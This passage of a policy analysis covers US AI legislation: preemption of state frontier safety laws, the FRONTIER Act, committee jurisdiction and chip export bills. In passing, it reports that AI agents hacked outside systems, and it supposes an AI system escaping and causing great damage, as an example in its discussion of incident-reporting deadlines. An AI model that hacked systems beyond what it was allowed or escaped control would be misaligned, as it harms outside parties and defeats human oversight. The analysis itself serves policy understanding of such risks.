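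Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their BEAD money not spent on building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order can't do this by itself, because a president can sue and sometimes withhold money, but only a court or Congress can displace a state law.

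Pressure can still work without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that relies mostly on notices to consumers. In February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

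In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which existing federal law would override parts of state laws like Colorado's. EPIC disputed that too. These federal actions give companies little certainty, since a later administration could drop the lawsuits and revoke the order.

### Two Republican plans for a national standard

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The White House asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability, shield developers from lawsuits and avoid creating a new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Technology companies praised the framework. Republican leaders promised to work with Democrats on a bill, but there was little sign of consensus.

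Blackburn and the White House, though both Republican, wanted very different national standards. Blackburn wrote her own framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Its full title includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos," which sounds close to the White House's aim. But while the White House wanted to protect developers from lawsuits, the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a broad new duty of care, under which developers would have to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users.

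### From a three-year freeze to a federal minimum

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft, was the first of these proposals to pair an override with serious duties for frontier developers. It would have barred states for three years from creating, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant everything a company does before release, including choosing training goals, fine-tuning the model and deciding whether it is safe enough. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced laws that apply to everyone.

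Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on training-data summaries and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The draft would also have "federalized" the three frontier laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the federal transparency and audit rules would have expired with the override unless Congress renewed them.

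Bullock thought the clause would block much more. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have to decide what it covers, and he expected them to consider what a state law does, not just what it names. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state rule on how chatbots talk to children if a company could obey it only by retraining the model. The clause would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI meant to produce child sexual abuse material.

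This was a bad political trade because the draft offered child-safety groups nothing and threatened laws they cared about. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

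The sponsors responded with a much narrower clause in July's FRONTIER Act. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification related to those risks
- reports of safety incidents

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the ones to override. States would keep laws that protect minors, rules for companies and people that use AI, laws that don't single out AI developers, and control over their own purchases. California's training-data law should also survive, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

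The override clause in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) still has flaws. It has no start date, so it would presumably take effect on signing, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, California could not enforce its own framework requirement, and no federal one would apply. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the auditing institute AVERI asked for state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready. Delaying the override by a year would mostly close this gap.

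The incident-reporting part also covers any "AI model," although the federal reporting duty applies only to frontier developers. A state might be unable to make a smaller developer report the theft of its model, even though no federal law would require a report. The word "new" could mean duties that states adopt after the federal law, which would not override SB 53, or any duty beyond the federal ones. The sponsors clearly intend the broader meaning, but a state's lawyers could argue for the narrower one.

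This override never expires, unlike the June draft's. If the federal rules became outdated, states could not fill the gap unless Congress acted again.

Trahan's November outline replaces this clause with "floor preemption," which would leave more protective state laws in place. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, is drafting a bill that would also set a federal minimum. He has long accepted that a reasonable federal standard could displace state rules, but he would reject a bill that stops states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast.

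Without bill text, it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is "more protective." Even comparing fines could be hard. New York can impose fines of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day. New York's maximum is higher for a violation that lasts one day, but the federal maximum could be higher for one that lasts ten. One model is the Clean Air Act, which sets national standards but has let California, with a federal waiver, adopt stricter ones for vehicles. Having an agency decide spares companies some lawsuits, but it also lets a hostile administration refuse or withdraw permission.

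### One state duty under each option

New York's rule that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours shows what the options would do in practice.

| Option | Example | Would the 72-hour rule survive? | Federal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full override | 2025 moratorium | No, for ten years | None |
| Override with a time limit | June 2026 draft | Probably not, for three years | 15 days |
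| Narrow override | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No, with no end date | 72 hours |
| Federal minimum | Trahan's November outline | Yes, if it is stricter than the federal rule | Not yet published |

The June draft would have given developers five times as long as New York does to report most incidents. The FRONTIER Act would leave the deadline unchanged for New Yorkers, so they would lose little at first, but the state would lose the power to change it. After an AI system escaped and did great damage within two days, for example, New York could shorten its deadline to 24 hours only if federal law set a minimum standard and allowed stricter state rules. A 72-hour federal minimum would still override California's 15-day deadline.

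### Who wants one rule, and who doesn't

Industry groups argue that fifty sets of rules would slow companies down and hurt small ones most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said the goal is a harmonized national approach, not preemption for its own sake. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can collect to do it.

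That is a real conflict, but the FRONTIER Act would not resolve it, because the bill leaves child protection to the states. The three frontier laws are much less burdensome. Their transparency rules are nearly identical, and they apply to very few companies, none of them small. A developer that reported every incident within 72 hours, and the most urgent ones within 24, would meet all three deadlines. The industry has a better argument about future frontier laws, which may not match as well as the first three. States enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2025 alone.

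CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast reported. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence for overriding a few rules about catastrophic risk.

Governors and other state officials reply that they have acted and Congress has not. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said that her state was "setting the rules of the road," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. States can also try different rules, and Congress can copy the ones that work. The FRONTIER Act came about in roughly this way. Some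 of the June draft's transparency provisions repeat California's almost word for word.

The best reply is that states can't regulate AI well enough. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors. Because developers also pay the auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and the state has no realistic way to get a better one. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the staff and expertise for this kind of regulation. This is a strong case for a federal law, but it doesn't show that Congress should stop states from adding to one. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, which is close to the division in the FRONTIER Act.

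Safety advocates worry most that a federal override would block state laws that haven't been written yet. States pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does, so an override could lock in the standards of 2026 while the models keep getting more dangerous. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." An expiry date would reduce this risk, though three years is a long time in AI. But if opponents reject any override, there may be no federal law at all. Bullock, who opposed the June draft as written, thought that doing nothing was no longer defensible.

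Conservative opponents distrust both Washington and the technology companies. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June. The constitutional objection is that the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states any power not given to the federal government. This objection had some force against the 2025 moratorium, which made no exception for how states run their own courts and elections. It is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and companies sell frontier models nationwide. The bill's exception for child-safety laws also answers part of Blackburn's complaint. Roy spoke before the sponsors narrowed the override, but his wording left little room for compromise.

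### Was preemption the real obstacle?

The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws came with no federal safety standard, so Congress had only the override itself to disagree about. A senator who wanted strict rules and one who wanted states to be left alone had the same reason to vote against it.

The answer is less clear for 2026, when the sponsors narrowed the override in July and reactions before and after can be compared. The consumer group Public Knowledge went from criticizing the proposal to backing it after the change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Bullock had predicted this kind of shift, writing that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly replaced state frontier laws one for one. The breadth of the override was the problem for these groups, and better drafting solved much of it.

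Other opponents disagreed about what the federal standard should require. The industry group NetChoice attacked the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" even though that draft contained the wider override. If companies wanted only uniformity, they should have accepted one demanding national rule. According to Bullock, the draft would also have turned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, into a rulemaking agency, although the White House's March framework had asked Congress not to create a new one. On the other side, Butler said that Congress should match the strongest state protections and that courts could then settle any direct conflicts in the ordinary way. He and Lieu object more to a weak national standard than to having one at all.

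Only a smaller group seems to reject preemption on any terms. Roy may belong to it, and so may the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, whose president opposed any limit on states' authority over AI development, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Preemption did block agreement, but by late 2026 the dispute over it was mostly about how strict the federal rules should be. Companies would accept light federal duties in exchange for an override, but not heavy ones, while most Democrats would accept an override only if the duties were heavy.

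The midterm elections changed this bargain but did not end it. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues, enough to pass a federal minimum without any Republican votes. They will hold 56 seats in the Senate, so cloture will still require at least four Republicans. A bill that leaves every stricter state law in place offers those senators little of what led Obernolte to negotiate.

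## Getting a safety bill through committee and to a vote

Even if sponsors settled the dispute over state laws, they would still need a committee chair to schedule a markup and a party leader to schedule a vote. The committee stage is unusually difficult for AI bills because a single bill can fall under the jurisdiction of four or five committees.

### Which committees handle AI

| Part of a safety bill | House committee | Senate committee |
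|---|---|---|
| Duties on private AI developers | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science and Transportation |
| Federal research, standards and testing | Science, Space and Technology | Commerce, Science and Transportation |
| Lawsuits against developers and new crimes | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
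| Federal agencies' own use of AI | Oversight and Government Reform | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |

The division is rough, and other committees also take an interest in AI. At a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, members asked about chatbots in federal offices, pornographic deepfakes, military targeting, energy use and whether the AI race might end in "our own destruction," according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Of these topics, only chatbots in federal offices fall clearly within the Oversight Committee's power to write laws.

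The Speaker of the House can refer a bill to several committees and name one as the lead. Energy and Commerce leads on the FRONTIER Act, and its own materials describe its jurisdiction as the broadest of any committee of its kind. The Science Committee also has the bill, "for a period to be subsequently determined by the Speaker," according to the House record. Each committee considers only the parts within its jurisdiction. Once the lead committee has approved a bill, the Speaker can set a deadline for the other committee and take the bill away if that committee misses it. Chairs also often waive their committee's turn in exchange for a written acknowledgment that it keeps its claim to the subject.

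A second referral doesn't have to kill a bill that the Speaker wants, but it lets another chair ask for changes. Chairs want new powers to go to agencies they oversee, so choosing between the Commerce Department and Homeland Security also means choosing between committees. This is less of a problem in the Senate, which usually sends a bill to one committee based on the bill's main subject.

The majority party's leaders control the floor schedule in both chambers, so a bill that clears committee isn't guaranteed a vote. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent if no senator objects, but a single objection can force the leader to spend a week on cloture votes and debate. When a leader blames a crowded calendar, the underlying problem may therefore be a lack of agreement on the bill.

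### The safety bills of 2023 and 2024

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then majority leader, tried to get around the committees' divisions by starting the work himself. In 2023 he organized nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" where senators heard from technology executives, researchers and others. The roadmap that followed in May 2024 recommended at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). The roadmap left the committees to write the bills.

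Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the legislation failed partly because of the secrecy, which kept the press and the public from learning why the bills were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The delay probably did more damage than the secrecy. Schumer had chosen the forums by June 2023, but the Senate Commerce Committee rescheduled its markup several times and did not vote on its main AI bills until 31 July 2024.

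The Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills in one day, but Mintz immediately doubted, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), that Congress had time to pass them. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, a permanent legal basis. The institute's standards would have been voluntary. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Another bill would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems.

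The most demanding of the ten came from John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Companies that deployed "critical-impact" AI would have had to assess its risks in detail and certify that they met federal testing standards, according to *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (Office of Senator John Thune, 2024). They would have certified themselves, but they would have had to report any failure to meet a standard, and the Commerce Department could then have ordered further action. These duties depended on how a company used AI rather than on how powerful the model was, so a developer could probably have trained a dangerous model and run it internally without having to meet any of them.

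The bill had eight sponsors, four from each party. The committee passed it by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), so there is no record of how each member voted. Thune asked Schumer to bring it to the floor as soon as possible, but the committee didn't formally report the bill to the Senate until 18 December, according to the printed text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). That was 140 days after the committee vote and 16 days before the Congress ended.

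The voice votes also hid some serious opposition. Ted Cruz, then the committee's top Republican, said he would oppose the AI bills unless sponsors amended them before they reached the floor, according to the consultancy FGS Global (2024). He called AI's existential dangers "all theoretical" and wanted legislation to be "incremental and targeted," the newsletter Transformer reported. He also won an amendment to the Future of AI Innovation Act that would stop federal agencies from telling developers to design systems "in an equitable way." Lobbying by the largest AI companies is a poor explanation for that bill's failure, because OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed it.

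The House Science Committee approved nine bipartisan AI bills on 11 September 2024, mostly on research, education and standards, according to DLA Piper (2024). Separately, a bipartisan House task force led by Obernolte and Lieu was studying what Congress should do. Its 24 members came from committees with a claim to jurisdiction over AI, but House leaders had set it up to write a report, not legislation, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* (2024). The task force released its report on 17 December, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Lieu called it "only the first step," but it came too late for this Congress to take further steps.

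After the November 2024 election, Congress had 24 legislative days left. Axios (2024) pointed out that Republicans had little reason to make deals when they could wait a few weeks and take control, while Democrats most wanted to confirm President Biden's judges. MacKenzie's *The Lame Duck Dozen* listed twelve bipartisan AI bills that had already cleared committee, none projected to cost more than $50 million. Obernolte was "very optimistic" about the Safety Institute bill, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*.

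Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson tried to assemble an AI package for a must-pass bill, but they never reached a deal, according to Axios (2024). A few Republican senators had kept several AI measures out of the year-end bills, including Cruz, who considered the measures an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation (Axios, 2024). The AI provisions that passed in the defense bill were mostly instructions for the military to try out and adopt AI, according to Mintz (2024).

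Congress was short of time, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act suggests that this was not the whole problem, because a popular bill that runs out of time can pass soon afterward in the next Congress. The Commerce Committee had approved that bill at the same July markup. Leaders included it in a spending package they unveiled on 17 December, according to Axios (2024), but Congress passed a shorter package without it. The next Congress passed the bill within four months.

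Thune became majority leader in January 2025 and could then schedule the vote he had asked Schumer to hold on the Thune-Klobuchar bill, but twenty months later he and Klobuchar had still not released a new version. A shortage of time on the Senate calendar does not easily explain that. Even if every bill from the July markup had become law, none would have required frontier developers as a group to limit catastrophic risks.

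### The push for a vote in September 2026

In September 2026, after several disclosures that AI agents had hacked outside systems, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill for federal testing of advanced models, arguing that the hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

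Party leaders can bring a bill to the floor without a markup, but this one would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley said that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up." That probably made the bill easier for Republicans to support, but it may also have made the bill easier to postpone, since the testing would continue without it.

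Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. Like President Trump, he opposed heavy restrictions on the industry.

Thune was more open to legislation. He said he was still working with Klobuchar on a bill he considered the "right approach," but he wasn't sure it would gain "any traction." Aides said the new bill built on the senators' 2024 bill. Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, was helping to write the new bill. His committee was working on a possible AI markup, but he set no public date and asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?"

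That agreement depended on satisfying Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, who was not part of the negotiations. She wanted strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards," and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. In October she published her own framework, which added continuous testing and reports of serious failures. Republicans could approve a bill in committee without her, but they needed at least seven Democrats on the Senate floor, and few would want to back an AI bill that she opposed.

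John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call that he did not "see a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote." He also mentioned the tight timetable and other priorities, but the lack of a solution ready for a vote is the more convincing explanation. Several senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their party's policy lunch on 15 September, which suggests that Republicans were not close to a deal and that time was not the only obstacle.

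The permitting law is better evidence. Senate leaders found time for it in November because 73 senators were ready to move ahead. Committees can also work fast when members agree. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The House Committee on Energy and Commerce Advances 17 Bills* reports that the committee approved all 17 in one markup that summer, including a bill to protect families from the energy costs of AI data centers, which passed 44 to 0.

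Lack of time still mattered, mainly because members needed longer to negotiate. Negotiators had worked on permitting for years before that bill appeared, while many members began paying serious attention to frontier safety only seven weeks before an election. Even willing negotiators might not have settled the questions of audits, liability and state laws that fast, and extra floor days in September would not have given them much more time to negotiate.

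By 4 December, several bills and drafts were circulating, but lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which core ideas to include, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Even Cruz, who had dismissed existential danger as theoretical in 2024, now hoped that the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

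### Is the FRONTIER Act stuck?

A bill that is going somewhere usually has a markup date. It often has a companion bill in the other chamber, which shows that someone there will fight for it, and a sponsor who leads a party or chairs a committee can help it get scheduled. The FRONTIER Act lacked all three in the available records:

- **Markup date:** The House record showed no action by 9 September beyond the referrals on 23 July. That meant little so soon after introduction, with a summer recess in between. By December it was more telling, but Trahan was still rewriting the bill, so a chair had no settled text to put before the committee.
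- **Companion bill:** There appears to be no Senate version. Lau and colleagues give only a House number for the FRONTIER Act, while they give both House and Senate numbers for the MATCH Act.
- **Leadership sponsor:** None of the six original sponsors was a party's floor leader or chaired either of the bill's two committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work in September as an example of what his party was doing about AI, which is helpful but isn't a promise of a vote.

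House sponsors can bypass a committee chair with a discharge petition, which forces a bill out of committee if 218 members sign it, but only after the bill has been there for 30 legislative days. That requirement is difficult to meet for a bill introduced in late July of an election year, and getting members to sign for a text its sponsors no longer agreed on would have been even harder.

The majority leader was writing the Thune-Klobuchar bill with help from the chairman of the relevant committee, but no text was public. Powerful sponsors can get a bill scheduled once there is a deal, but they evidently could not produce a deal by themselves.

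Several of the FRONTIER Act's disadvantages could disappear in January, when Trahan will have to reintroduce it. Jeffries is set to become Speaker. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who is in line to chair the Science Committee, named AI as a priority in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. She and Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, were ex officio co-chairs of their party's 2026 AI commission, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). The bill should therefore get through both committees more easily.

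The Senate will be harder than the House. Cantwell is expected to chair the Commerce Committee, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), so in 2027 a bill that doesn't meet her conditions may never get a markup. Democrats will also still need at least four Republican votes for cloture. A Senate companion bill with a Republican co-sponsor would therefore be a much better sign that a bill could pass than another House committee vote.

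### A new committee for AI?

Some members think the committee system itself is the problem. A select committee is one that a single chamber sets up for a particular subject, while a joint committee has members from both chambers. Either can write bills only if the resolution or law that creates it grants that power, and most of the current dispute is about whether a new committee would take this power away from existing ones.

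Obernolte wanted a House select committee on AI as early as February 2025. He told Axios (2025) that existing committees were resisting because they feared he would "steal their jurisdiction." He said he didn't mind if a bill later went to two or three of those committees, as long as there was a "nucleus" to get it started. In September 2026 Lieu privately pitched a bipartisan select committee to Democratic leaders. Jeffries declined to rule one out in October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it by November, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Semafor.

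The Senate had a similar argument during its Democratic leadership race. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, one of the sponsors of the 2024 Thune-Klobuchar bill, wrote to both candidates on 19 November, asking them to consider a select committee with enough "power and resources" to keep up with AI. He said it could complement the existing committees (Hickenlooper, 2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer, preferred a joint committee. He argued that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice until 1995.

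The best argument for a new committee is that it could resolve conflicts between bills. Today, one committee can approve a safety bill that relies on the Commerce Department while another approves one that relies on Homeland Security, and nobody below the party leaders is responsible for combining them. A dedicated committee could also hire specialist staff and keep working on the subject after news coverage declines.

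Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He has an interest in keeping the subject, but there is a reasonable argument for his position. The existing committees already have staff, agency relationships and several years of draft legislation, while a select committee would spend its first months hiring and arguing about its powers. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the incoming Finance Committee chairman, wanted to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea either.

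The House has tried both weak and strong select committees before. In 2007 it created one on global warming that could hold hearings but not write bills, and the climate bill that the House passed two years later came from the Energy and Commerce Committee. In 2002 the House let a select committee merge the standing committees' recommendations into a single bill creating the Department of Homeland Security, and passed the result about a month after its introduction. That committee included leaders from both parties and had a limited job.

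An AI committee without the power to write bills would probably repeat the 2024 task force, which had members from the right committees and produced a respectable report but no law. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen have promised that a new committee would complement the existing ones, which makes the idea easier to accept but removes much of what could make it useful. The 2002 model would do more, because each committee could write its part of a safety bill by a fixed date, and a temporary panel could then settle the conflicts and send one text to the floor. Committee leaders would probably resist this version the most.

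When Schumer won the leadership vote on 1 December, he had not taken a position on a new committee. His spokesperson said he had spent months working with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda, which suggests he plans to rely on them. Three days later, according to AP, senators still had not decided.

Van Hollen also wanted to change how the Senate handles bills after committee. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) quotes him comparing the chamber to "a glacier." According to IBTimes UK, he endorsed a proposal from Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, to speed up floor votes on bipartisan bills that a committee has approved. The bills would need a two-thirds majority to pass. If all 100 senators voted, the 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to reach 67 votes, instead of the four they need for cloture. The change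 would help a popular bill waiting for floor time but do little for a frontier safety bill that cannot yet count on 60 votes.

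## Writing a chip export bill

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules and grants licenses, can already restrict chip sales. Drafters of a chip export bill therefore have to decide which ways of obtaining chips to block and how much discretion to leave to officials.

### Four routes to advanced computing

A Chinese company that wants to train a large AI model can buy chips legally if BIS grants a license. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues.

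It can also buy smuggled chips. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Or it can rent chips that never enter China. Megaspeed also sold computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Finally, it can use chips that Chinese factories make with the help of imported machines.

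| Route | Bill | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchase | GAIN AI Act | Put US buyers ahead of Chinese ones |
| Licensed purchase | AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips; give Congress notice before sales of weaker ones |
| Smuggling | Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect diverted chips |
| Renting abroad | Remote Access Security Act; recent additions to AI OVERWATCH | Extend export controls to remote use |
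| Making chips in China | MATCH Act | Restrict chipmaking machines from the US and its allies |

Closing one route makes the others more valuable. A sales ban, for example, raises the price a smuggler can charge. The RESTRICT Act would have this weakness if Congress passed it alone.

### US buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would require a license to sell advanced chips to any company that is located or headquartered in a country of concern or has a parent company there. The Senate Banking Committee's text pairs the license with a certification that US customers have priority.

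The argument for the bill is that when chips are scarce, sales to China make American companies wait for theirs. But this means the bill's effect depends on supply. If Nvidia had enough chips for everyone, it could satisfy the bill's priority rule and still sell to China, however dangerous the chips were.

The AI OVERWATCH Act keeps part of the idea. Before approving a sale, officials would have to certify that it would not reduce US buyers' supply of chips or major components, such as high-bandwidth memory.

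### Which chips AI OVERWATCH covers

The bill's main measure of a chip is "total processing performance," which is roughly the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) in December 2025. The bill covers data-center chips with a performance score of 4,800 or more, and some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their size. It also covers chips with fast memory or fast connections to other chips. The memory test matters because Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fall just below earlier export limits. Mast's bill would cover the H20 and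 anything better, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

This first version banned nothing permanently. Later versions added a category of "restricted" chips that BIS could not license for sale to China. The category includes chips that score 21,000 or more, which covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not the H200.

It also includes any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that scores 4,800 or more. This would stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limit. Oddly, though, BIS could license the H200, which scores 15,800, but not a new chip that scores 6,000.

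### One order through the 30-day review

Suppose a Chinese cloud company called Qinghe orders 40,000 H200s and 10,000 Blackwells. Under the bill as introduced, both kinds of chip need a license, and any license BIS granted before the bill became law is void. BIS must also refuse every application until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a strategy on chip exports. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could write it quickly if it wanted to sell chips, or delay it for years if it didn't.

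Suppose the strategy is finished and BIS wants to approve Qinghe's order. On Monday, 1 March 2027, it sends the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. It must certify that:

- enforceable safeguards will keep the buyer from helping China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations
- the sale won't reduce the supply of chips for US buyers
- the sale won't shrink the US lead over China in total computing power

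BIS can't issue the license before 31 March. If Congress does nothing, Qinghe could get its chips then. Congress can block the sale by enacting a joint resolution before that date, and the bill speeds up debate on it in both chambers. But the president can veto the resolution. If it reached him on 12 March, his ten days to decide would run until 24 March, leaving Congress six days to override a veto. Congress would therefore have to pass the resolution within about eleven days of first seeing the application.

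Supporters such as FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, point out that Congress has reviewed arms sales in this way since 1976. However, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales and none has blocked a sale. The review still has some influence, mostly because the State Department tells senior committee members about sales before the formal notice and usually waits if one objects. That custom requires both sides to cooperate, and Khawam doubts that an administration opposed to the AI OVERWATCH Act would.

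Qinghe would do worse under a June 2026 version that Mast offered as an amendment to the defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require BIS to refuse the Blackwells and would not let the president waive the ban. The H200s would still go through the 30-day review, but BIS would have to give 60 days' notice if it sent the notice between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer recess.

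This version adds a certification that the sale would not harm national security. But it drops the fast-track rules, so a resolution against the H200 sale would probably need cloture in the Senate. Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April. It has no resolution clause. Congress would get 30 days' notice and could try to pass an ordinary law to block a sale.

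The certifications may therefore matter more than the vote. Commerce had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It is hard to see how an official could honestly certify that neither would help China's military, even indirectly. But the bill sets no penalty for a careless certification, so an administration determined to sell could probably certify the sales anyway.

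### Is the ban permanent?

Accounts of how long the ban on the best chips would last differ, apparently because they describe different drafts.

| Version | How long the ban would last |
|---|---|
| As introduced, December 2025 | No ban beyond the temporary freeze |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | No end date |
| House amendment, June 2026 | No end date |
| Banks's summary, July 2026 | 18 months |
| Revised version, November 2026, reported by Lau and colleagues | Permanent |
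| Version agreed for the final defense bill, reported by Eastland | At least 18 months |

The July figure comes from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), which described the bill as extending President Trump's existing policy. Eastland gives the most recent account, so 18 months is the better guide to what Congress may pass. But "at least" could mean that the ban lapses unless renewed, or that it continues until lifted. Only the final text can show which is meant, and it had not been released as of 3 December.

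Even the versions with no end date could weaken over time. Two years after the administration submitted its strategy, BIS could change the thresholds if an interagency committee agreed and the change would not harm national security. Raising the 21,000 limit could allow sales that the original ban blocked.

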